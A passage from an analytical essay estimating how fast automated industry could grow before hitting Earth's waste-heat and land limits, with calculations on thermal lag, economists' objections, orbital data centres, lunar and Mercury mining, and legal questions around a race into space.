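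During those 21 doublings, robots would mostly come from existing factories, mines and power stations. Robot makers would gain a lot of experience, but steelmakers and mining companies would gain very little, because their output would hardly have to grow. The next table applies the experience curves to nine doublings instead of 30.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Final doubling time after 30 doublings | After 9 doublings |
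|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | less than a second | 17 hours |

If we count doublings from power use, only the most extreme curve gives a doubling time of less than a day. The middle case gives 6.5 weeks, slightly slower than rats breed. That would still be very fast, but it doesn't support the idea that robots would reach doubling times of hours before running out of sunlight.

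Nine doublings is the better count for the economy as a whole. Binder finds that robots and chips would make up only a small share of a fully automated economy's output, so even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow growth. By the same logic, making robots almost free would hardly speed it up. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure with a less favourable experience curve could slow the whole expansion. They also point out that an industrial explosion has less time to accelerate if it begins closer to the Earth's limits.

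Starting the count from humanoids is also somewhat arbitrary. Factories already have more than 4 million industrial robots, and counting from those leaves fewer than 25 doublings.

The figure of 100 trillion robots is probably too high as well, because it leaves no power for mines, furnaces or computers. Human bodies use about 0.8 TW, compared with 20 TW for the economy. If the machinery supporting robots used power in a similar proportion, 10 PW would be enough for about 4 trillion robots.

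### Warming that arrives late

Industry could grow past a heat ceiling before anyone felt much warming, because the oceans take a long time to heat up. This delay, called *thermal lag*, usually lasts decades or centuries, and it is much more dangerous when industry doubles every year.

Suppose the rate at which industry adds heat doubles every year until it reaches 2 PW, or 3.9 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Industry would have released half of the total heat in the final year. The total would equal only 17 months of heat at the final rate, or 5.7 watt-years per square metre (a watt-year is the energy that one watt supplies in a year).

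At first, most of this heat goes into roughly the top 75 metres of the ocean, which the wind keeps mixed. Warming that layer by one degree takes about 6.9 watt-years per square metre of the Earth's whole surface, including land. If no heat escaped, the surface would warm by 5.7/6.9, or 0.8 °C.

Some heat does escape. For each degree of warming, the Earth sheds about 1.3 more watts per square metre to space, and about 0.7 watts sink into the deep ocean. While industry grows at a steady rate, the warming so far is

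T = F / (6.9r + 1.3 + 0.7),

where F is the forcing and r is the growth rate per year, which for yearly doubling is 0.69. This gives 3.9/6.8, or about 0.6 °C. If industry then stayed at 2 PW, the planet would eventually warm by about 3 °C, so only a fifth of the warming would have appeared.

| Doubling time | Warming when added heat reaches 2 PW | Eventual warming at 2 PW |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.9 °C | 3 °C |
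| 2 years | 0.9 °C | 3 °C |
| 1 year | 0.6 °C | 3 °C |
| 3 months | 0.2 °C | 3 °C |
| 2 weeks | 0.03 °C | 3 °C |

The first row accounts for some warming of the deep ocean, which can become significant over decades. With doubling times of a few months or less, the warming would be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

A different simple model, in which heat also spreads gradually downward from the mixed layer, gives about 0.4 °C for yearly doubling. The Pinatubo eruption is a rough check. Its particles reduced the Earth's energy balance by about 3 watts per square metre at their peak, and the Earth cooled by half a degree. If the particles had stayed up permanently, the cooling would eventually have exceeded 2 °C.

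If growth stopped at 2 PW, the warming in the first model would rise from 0.6 °C to 0.9 °C within a year, to 1.6 °C within five years and to 1.9 °C within ten. The last degree would take centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly.

Waiting until the planet is dangerously warm to act would therefore be a serious mistake. If added heat doubled every year, it would reach 5.2 PW by the time the planet had warmed by 1.5 °C. Holding it at that level would eventually cause nearly 8 °C of warming, enough to make some regions deadly.

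But people could still avoid much of this future warming, because machines stop producing waste heat when they are switched off. If owners were willing to switch off half of what they had just built, cutting industry from 2 PW to 1 PW within a year or two, the eventual warming would be about 1.5 °C instead of 3 °C. Thermal lag would give them a little time to correct an overshoot.

### Why growth would slow before a ceiling

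Real growth would probably not continue at full speed until it hit a limit. Biologists often describe populations that run out of room with a *logistic* curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the room already used:

growth rate = r(1 − P/C),

where P is the present level and C is the ceiling. Suppose C is 5 PW and industry starts out doubling every year. Unchecked growth would reach 5 PW in eight years. On the logistic curve, industry would be only halfway there after eight years, and would reach 90% of the ceiling after 11 years and 99% after nearly 15. Nobody knows whether industry would follow this particular curve, but it shows how the last doubling could take longer than the table of ceilings suggests.

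Land would slow growth, probably because developers would use the sunniest and most convenient sites first and then have to build on worse ones. A panel in northern Europe would take about 2.3 times as long to generate as much energy as was used to make it as the same panel in the central Sahara. Miners would move to poorer ores, and landowners would demand higher rents.

Replacement would also take up a growing share of production. If film lasts a year and the area doubles every year, half of all new film replaces old film. Once the area stops growing, all new film is replacement, so making it adds no power.

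In the final year of yearly doubling, factories would produce enough panels to cover half the available area. If panels lasted ten years, factories would then need to replace only a tenth of the area each year, so their output would fall by about four-fifths. Investors who expected this would stop building panel factories before the land was full.

Waste heat doesn't automatically limit growth in the same way. A fusion plant works almost as well when the planet is a degree warmer, and most of the damage from that warming falls on people who don't own the plant. Unless heat is taxed or legally limited, industry could reach 1 PW without slowing down.

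Governments would have to start negotiating such a limit while industry was still far below it. Suppose industry doubled every year and a treaty took three years from first proposal to enforcement. To stop growth at 1 PW, negotiators would have to begin when industry was using 125 TW. By then its added heat would have warmed the planet by about 0.04 °C. Three years would be unusually fast. Countries discussed the high seas biodiversity treaty for nearly two decades, and it came into force two and a half years after they adopted it.

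Ordinary regulation might not slow growth enough to limit waste heat. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, gives a doubling time of roughly a year even under heavy regulation. If that is right, capping heat would require rules written for that purpose.

### The case against explosive growth

Many economists doubt that growth will ever come close to these rates, partly because of diminishing returns. In a simple growth model, output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines. The economy can keep doubling at the same speed only if α is exactly 1, so that twice as many machines produce twice as much. If α is even slightly lower, growth gradually fades. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that forecasts of explosive growth rest on this "knife edge", and calls sustained growth of 30% a year hard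 to imagine.

Whether α is exactly 1 matters for growth that continues forever, but industry needs only about eight doublings to fill the land with panels. If wear is ignored, each doubling takes 2^(1−α) times as long as the one before. With α = 0.9, an economy whose first doubling took one year would need 10.3 years for eight doublings instead of 8. With α = 0.7, it would need 18.5 years. Wear would lengthen these times, but even the slower case is far faster than any economic growth in history.

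The same essay cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Binder replies that his yearly doubling needs no new ideas, because the economy grows by building more of the machines it already has. This answers the objection for yearly doubling but not for Shulman's doubling in a month, which depends on much better technology.

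Vinding's argument also relies on slowing innovation, and he notes that economists generally forecast declining growth. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that the computing power used for the largest AI training runs did not seem to have kept growing rapidly after 2018, but AI companies have since increased it enormously.

Consumer demand might also fail to keep up with production. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving factories unused like China's empty apartment blocks. Binder's 20-month doubling time partly avoids this problem because it assumes that half of output goes to people. But people would then have to want twice as much every 20 months, which would become less plausible after the first few doublings.

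The most serious economic objection concerns *weak links*, the tasks that machines do badly and that other tasks depend on. Unlimited free software would not make an economy infinitely rich, because somebody would still have to drive the trucks and treat the patients. If tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another, making a share s of them free and unlimited multiplies output by about

1/(1 − s).

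Automating software in this way, when it makes up 2% of the economy, raises output by only 2%. Automating 95% of tasks raises output 20-fold. Most of the gain therefore comes late, so Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this kind to American history. It finds that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers, so automation has helped mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), the model projects output only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

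Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth rises to 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest case Jones considers. It predicts at least 30% because, it argues, automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes. An economy doubles in 5.7 years at 13% growth and in 2.6 years at 30%. If power use kept growing at the same rate from 20 TW, it would reach the heat ceiling of 1 PW in 32 years at 13% and in 15 years at 30%.

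*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck will be checking the machines' work. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% left to human overseers would limit growth. But by Binder's reasoning about tasks that only people can do, production could still grow about 100-fold before it ran short of workers. A hundred times today's power use is 2 PW, which would produce enough waste heat to warm the planet by 3 °C, so this bottleneck would not limit industry until it had reached that level of heating.

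The same paper cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Binder objects that such estimates assume AI hardly improves. They may be reasonable for the systems of 2023, but we can learn little from them about an economy in which machines can do every job.

Another reply is that economists are forecasting the wrong quantity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that GDP can grow slowly while physical industry grows fast. As goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on services that machines haven't improved, and those services dominate GDP. Jones and Tonetti's 4% is therefore not a forecast of how many factories or power stations there will be. But physical industry can have weak links too. If machines could do everything in a steelworks except repair the furnaces, steel output would depend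 on the number of repair workers.

Both sides' calculations could be right, because they disagree mainly about how soon machines could do nearly all physical work. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables can show how fast factories could multiply without workers, but not when robots will be able to do jobs such as repairing a furnace.

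## What the ceilings imply for the timing of expansion into space

Once waste heat or a shortage of land stops industry from growing on Earth, it can keep growing only in space. Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. Companies will probably move before the Earth fills up, when the next machine is cheaper or quicker to install in space. Several are already trying this with data centres, while the 1 PW heat ceiling is still more than five doublings away.

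### Thirty-one more doublings

The sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, according to Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a Google paper on computing in orbit. The Earth intercepts 174 PW of this, or one part in 2.2 billion, which agrees with Shulman's figure. Going from all of the Earth's sunlight to all of the sun's takes

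log₂(2.2 billion) = 31 doublings.

Davidson and colleagues round the ratio to a billion, which gives 30.

| Level | Power | Doublings from 20 TW | Time if industry doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C of warming from added heat | 1 PW | 5.6 | 5.6 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174 PW | 13.1 | 13 years |
| A millionth of the sun's output | 386,000 PW | 24.2 | 24 years |
| A thousandth of the sun's output | 386 million PW | 34.2 | 34 years |
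| All of the sun's output | 386 billion PW | 44.1 | 44 years |

If industry doubled every 30 years instead, as energy use has done recently, the last 31 doublings would take more than 900 years.

Distance would slow the fastest growth, because cargo takes about 15 months to travel from the Earth to the main asteroid belt on a fuel-saving path. Industry could keep doubling every few weeks only within a group of factories close together. Sunlight in the belt is also about seven times weaker than near the Earth.

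### The energy to reach orbit

A satellite 650 kilometres up, the altitude in Google's design, moves at 7.5 kilometres per second. At that speed each kilogram has 28 megajoules of kinetic energy, and lifting it that high takes another 6. Putting a kilogram into this orbit therefore takes at least 34 megajoules, about the energy in a litre of petrol.

Rockets use roughly nine times as much energy because they also have to accelerate their own fuel. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that fuel for SpaceX's Starship will eventually cost about $8 per kilogram of cargo. At the prices they assume, $8 buys around 26 kilograms of propellant, including 5.6 kilograms of methane. Burning the methane releases about 280 megajoules, and making the liquid oxygen takes perhaps 20 more.

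SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini communications satellite weighs 575 kilograms, and the Google paper estimates that its panels generate 28 kilowatts. That is 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching each kilowatt of capacity takes about 6.2 gigajoules. In constant sunlight, each kilowatt of capacity would generate that much energy in 71 days. If industry made the rocket's methane from carbon dioxide and water using solar electricity, the launch energy would roughly double, and the satellite would take nearly five months to generate it.

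Lighter panels would make up for their launch energy much sooner. Binder's 100-gram film would do so in about a day, since a square metre could produce 340 watts in orbit instead of an average of 40 on the ground. But bare plastic would soon break down in orbit, and the film would need a frame to keep it facing the sun.

Energy wouldn't prevent expansion into orbit, but launch energy has to come from the Earth's own limited supply because satellites can't refuel rockets on the ground. If industry on Earth stopped growing at 1 PW and used a tenth of its power for launches, it could add about 260 TW of satellites a year.

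Exhaust would probably become a problem much sooner. Launching 1 TW of satellites as heavy as Starlink's would release around 260 million tonnes of water vapour, probably more than half of it in the stratosphere or above. The Hunga Tonga volcano put about 150 million tonnes into the stratosphere in 2022, raising the stratosphere's water content by roughly a tenth. Launching a petawatt would match about a thousand such eruptions, and the launches would have to be repeated every time the satellites wore out. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX promises to deploy its satellites in phases so that it can monitor effects on the atmosphere.

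### Cooling without air

A satellite can shed heat only by radiating it. A flat radiator with two exposed faces sheds about

2 × 0.9 × σT⁴

watts per square metre, where 0.9 is a typical emissivity (how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator). In low orbit, it also absorbs about 100 watts per square metre of infrared from the Earth.

| Radiator temperature | Net heat shed per square metre | Area per megawatt |
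|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 730 W | 1,400 m² |
| 57 °C | 1,110 W | 900 m² |
| 77 °C | 1,430 W | 700 m² |
| 127 °C | 2,510 W | 400 m² |

At the panel efficiency the Google paper assumes for Starlink, generating a megawatt takes about 3,700 square metres of solar panels, more than twice the area that even a fairly cool radiator would need for the same power.

SpaceX's planned data-centre satellites, called Starmind, would have solar panels that produce up to 250 kilowatts and 110 square metres of double-sided radiators, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. This works out to 440 square metres of radiator per megawatt. Shedding the full 250 kilowatts would require radiators at nearly 120 °C, much hotter than the coolant in ordinary data centres. SpaceX may intend to run its chips very hot or to average well below peak power.

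Moving heat from small chips to large radiators is a harder problem, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave it for future work. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels, which should shorten the distance the heat travels.

### Sending down power, goods or information

Power beamed from space does little to raise the Earth's heat ceiling, because each watt delivered adds about 1.2 watts of heat, about as much as a watt delivered from solar panels in the Sahara.

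Beaming power down from space also saves little land. In the late 1970s, NASA and the US Department of Energy designed a satellite that would send 5 gigawatts of microwave power to an oval antenna 10 by 13 kilometres across, or 49 watts per square metre. That is only slightly better than Binder's film. But most sunlight would pass through the antenna, so crops could grow underneath.

Importing heavy goods could make the heat problem worse. Anything that falls to Earth from far away arrives with about 63 megajoules of energy per kilogram, nearly all of which heats the air. Making a kilogram of steel on Earth takes about 21 megajoules, so importing it from an asteroid would add three times as much heat. Imports would reduce heat only for goods that take more than about 63 megajoules per kilogram to make, such as computer chips.

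Computing is the easiest industry to move off Earth, because its output is information. Shulman suggests billions of AI researchers could work in orbit and send back results such as drug designs. A signal to the Moon and back takes 2.6 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter for research but would be too long for controlling a robot on Earth.

The computers would have to be fairly far away, though. At an altitude of 650 kilometres, about 24% of the infrared leaving a sun-facing panel hits the Earth. A panel that absorbs 92% of the sunlight and converts 25% to electricity absorbs 3.7 watts of sunlight for each watt of computing. If it orbits above the line between day and night, most of that light would have missed the Earth, so each watt of computing would add about 0.9 watts of heat to the Earth, nearly as much as panels in the Sahara would. In geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up,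 the figure falls to 0.02 watts. Satellites that pass over the day side of the Earth also shade it, which offsets some of the heat.

Low orbit is probably too small for this heat to matter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the band above the line between day and night has room for terawatts of computing. This seems reasonable, since panels covering 1% of a ring 50 kilometres wide would produce about 6 TW. That is less than a third of the power humanity uses now, so most growth beyond the Earth's ceilings would have to happen in higher orbits or around the sun.

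### When space becomes cheaper

The Google paper compares the cost of launching a solar-powered satellite with the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that American data centres spend on power each year. The next table applies the paper's assumptions for Starlink, including a five-year satellite life, to several launch prices.

| Launch price per kg | Basis | Launch cost per kilowatt per year | Per kilowatt-hour |
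|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | Falcon 9 today | $14,700 | $1.68 |
| $200 | Possible by about 2035 | $810 | 9 cents |
| $60 | SpaceX's cost if it reuses Starship parts 10 times | $240 | 3 cents |
| $15 | SpaceX's cost if it reuses them 100 times | $60 | 0.7 cents |
| $8 | Fuel alone | $32 | 0.4 cents |

Reaching a launch price of $200 per kilogram by 2035 would take about 180 Starship launches a year, if prices keep falling by 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stress that this is not a full economic analysis. Their comparison favours space because the price of power on Earth includes the cost of building the power station, while the launch cost leaves out the cost of building the satellite. Building the satellite at $1,000 per kilogram would add about $4,100 a year per kilowatt, five times the cost of launching it at $200 per kilogram.

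Delays on Earth could still make space worthwhile early. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* reports that new large data centres in the United States and Europe wait five to eight years for a grid connection. Suppose a $30,000 AI chip uses a kilowatt, including its supporting equipment, and lasts five years. Leaving it idle for a year wastes $6,000 of its value, more than the $4,100 needed to launch a kilowatt at $200 per kilogram. Launch is far too expensive for this today. Space Insider estimates that it costs about $74,000 per chip on a Falcon 9, compared with $1,600 at SpaceX's long-term target for Starship.

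Limits on waste heat would also push industry into space. Shulman suggests that governments could divide heat quotas among countries, perhaps by population. If companies could trade the quotas, the price would rise until some found it cheaper to leave Earth. Computing would probably go first. If it used half of all power, moving it to distant orbits would let everything left on Earth double its power use once more under the same heat ceiling.

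The difficulty of repairs could delay the move into space. Technicians on Earth can replace chips that fail, but a satellite would have to carry spares. If 5% of the working chips failed each year, an average of about 12% would be broken over five years. Factories in space would also need thousands of parts that only Earth's supply chains can make, at least at first.

### Orbital data centres in 2026

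Google's Project Suncatcher would link satellites by laser so that their chips could work together. The paper describes a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre, in which neighbours are about 100 to 200 metres apart. In the laboratory, the team sent data across a short gap at 800 gigabits per second in each direction.

The team also fired protons at Google's AI chips. The memory began to malfunction only at almost three times the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose. The team estimates that radiation would silently corrupt about one answer in 3 million. That is probably acceptable for answering questions, but the team says the effect on training new models needs more study.

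SpaceX has a much larger plan, and on 25 November 2026 the FCC approved up to a million of its Starmind satellites. At 250 kilowatts each, they would produce up to 250 gigawatts. That is about four times what the world's data centres use now, but it would have to double 12 times to reach a petawatt.

If the data center satellites weighed as much per kilowatt as Starlink satellites, launching them all would take about 26,000 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each. Replacing them every five years would take 14 flights a day. *Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Starship's two most recent test flights each carried 26 Starlink satellites. Mechanical arms at the Texas launchpad caught a returning Starship in midair, but its booster had exploded a day earlier (*SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

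Other companies are at an early stage. Wall reports that Google and the start-up Starcloud have launched test satellites. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) says that a plan from Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin is awaiting approval.

SpaceX has given different dates. It aims to launch the first Starmind satellite in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wall. In its stock-market filing, it said it could begin deployment as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. The FCC requires one working satellite by November 2033.

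Scientific American reports that SpaceX told the FCC space would be the cheapest place to run AI within a few years. The Next Web points out that the company's legal disclosures to investors contradict Elon Musk's public claims, including his prediction that orbit will have more AI capacity than Earth within five years. Amazon, a competitor, called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Given current launch prices, the sceptics seem right about the next few years, but they could be wrong about the 2030s if Starship becomes as cheap as SpaceX hopes.

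These companies are moving for commercial and regulatory reasons, not because the Earth is close to a physical limit. SpaceX's filing emphasises growing demand for AI, the speed of deployment and the land and grid costs it would avoid. New Atlas describes the plan as a way around local zoning and permit disputes. CBS News reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections.

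Google's reason is more long-term. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect demand for AI to keep growing, and think space may eventually be the easiest place to expand. SpaceX also has a distant goal, 44 doublings away. An FCC notice quotes its description of the satellites as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full output of its star.

Permits for projects in space also meet opposition. The FCC approved SpaceX's application after ten months, a much shorter wait than for a grid connection, but it received more than 1,500 public comments. Astronomers worried about the visibility of the stars, and competitors worried about collisions.

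### Building with material from the Moon, asteroids and Mercury

In *The Moon Should Be a Computer*, Shams (2025) gives waste heat as the main reason for leaving Earth, writing that a hundredfold increase in energy use would make the planet "downright uninhabitable". That is too strong, since the 2 PW of heat added by such an increase would eventually cause about 3 °C of warming. He thinks debris from collisions would soon make low orbit unusable, so he proposes sending self-replicating machines to the Moon to mine silicon and cover the surface with chips.

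He estimates that half of the Moon could support a billion times the computing power of Colossus, an AI data centre that used 150 megawatts when he wrote. At Colossus's efficiency, that would take 150 PW, but only about 13 PW of sunlight reaches the Moon. Panels with 25% efficiency on half of its surface would produce 1.6 PW, enough for about 10 million data centres like Colossus. Reaching a billion times its computing power would require chips nearly a hundred times as efficient.

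The Moon would therefore be more useful as a source of material than as a place for panels. Escaping its gravity takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, 22 times less than escaping the Earth's. Because there is no air to slow the cargo, an electric launcher could throw it into space from a long track. At 50% efficiency, the launcher would use about a fiftieth of the energy a rocket needs to carry the same cargo from the Earth into low orbit. Lunar soil contains plenty of silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, but very little carbon, so silicon panels would make more sense there than plastic film.

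Space industry would start very small, however. In 1980, a NASA study described a 100-tonne lunar factory that could copy itself in a year. A petawatt of satellites as heavy as Starlink's would weigh about 20 billion tonnes. Starting from 100 tonnes, reaching that would take

log₂(20 billion / 100) = 27.6 doublings,

or almost 28 years. Industry on Earth could reach 1 PW in under six years at the same speed, because it starts from 20 TW. Even if rockets delivered a million tonnes of machinery to the Moon, factories there would need another 14 years. At equal growth rates, industry on Earth would therefore reach its heat ceiling long before industry in space was large enough to take over.

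Importing the lightest and most complex parts, such as chips, from Earth would help lunar factories. If they made the other 95% of each machine by mass, each tonne of parts launched would support 20 tonnes of machinery.

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described a much larger project: taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun, starting with one square kilometre of panels on the planet. They assumed that the collectors would convert a third of the sunlight, that a tenth of the energy would go into lifting material off Mercury, that half of the material would be usable, and that turning it into working collectors would take five years. On those assumptions, machines would dismantle the planet in about 31 years, taking most of it apart in the last four years.

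The arithmetic is roughly right. In five years, one square metre of collector could lift enough material for almost 700 more, which means doubling about every six months. But the calculation leaves out waste heat. Lifting most of Mercury into space in four years would take about 190 million watts per square metre of its surface. If 1% of that turned to heat on the ground, the surface would reach roughly 2,100 °C and melt. Keeping it below about 730 °C would make the work take more than a century.

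A smaller swarm would avoid much of this difficulty. The last five doublings use 97% of the material, so stopping before them would leave nearly all of Mercury in place and still capture about 1% of the sun's output.

### What a one-year lead is worth

Shulman's argument about a head start in occupying the oceans also applies to space. If the leading country's machines doubled every month, they would multiply 4,096-fold in a year. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the leading country's robots could be on the Moon and all the asteroids before a rival caught up technologically, and that its industry would by then be too strong for anyone to dislodge the robots.

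Such a large advantage depends on several uncertain assumptions. Asteroids are more than a year's travel away for most cargo, so the leader couldn't keep doubling every month across the belt. A rival could also start with more machines. A 100-tonne seed would grow to about 410,000 tonnes after 12 doublings, which is only 2,050 Starship loads to low orbit. Carrying that much to the asteroids would take several times as many flights, because the fuel must be launched too, but a large industrial power might manage it. The leader's government and people would also still be on Earth, where nuclear-armed rivals could threaten them.

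Sharing the sun's output could make a race into space less attractive. A thousandth of that output is 2 million times the sunlight reaching the Earth, so even small shares could make every country extremely rich. Governments might still fight for larger shares if they cared mainly about being stronger than their rivals.

Present law would restrain a race only weakly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, prohibits states from claiming territory in space, including by use or occupation. But it lets every state explore and use space freely and does not make clear who owns mined material, so a state could use up an asteroid without claiming to own it. A 2015 American law allows companies to keep what they extract. Shulman attributes the phrase "common heritage of all mankind" to the Outer Space Treaty, but similar wording appears in the 1979 Moon Agreement,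 which none of the leading space powers has ratified.

Companies are already disputing similar questions about orbits. Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's licence that the licence gives no rights to particular orbits. SpaceX replied that it had never claimed any, and that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. That figure counts narrow tubes around the planned orbits. It is of little use for judging the risk of collisions, because satellites in different orbits cross each other's paths at several kilometres per second.

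*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work on property rules for space before a race begins. A treaty would probably be easier to agree on while nobody knows who will lead. It would also need stronger protection against withdrawal than the Outer Space Treaty has. A state can leave that treaty with one year's notice, and in Shulman's example the state's machines would multiply 4,096-fold in that time.
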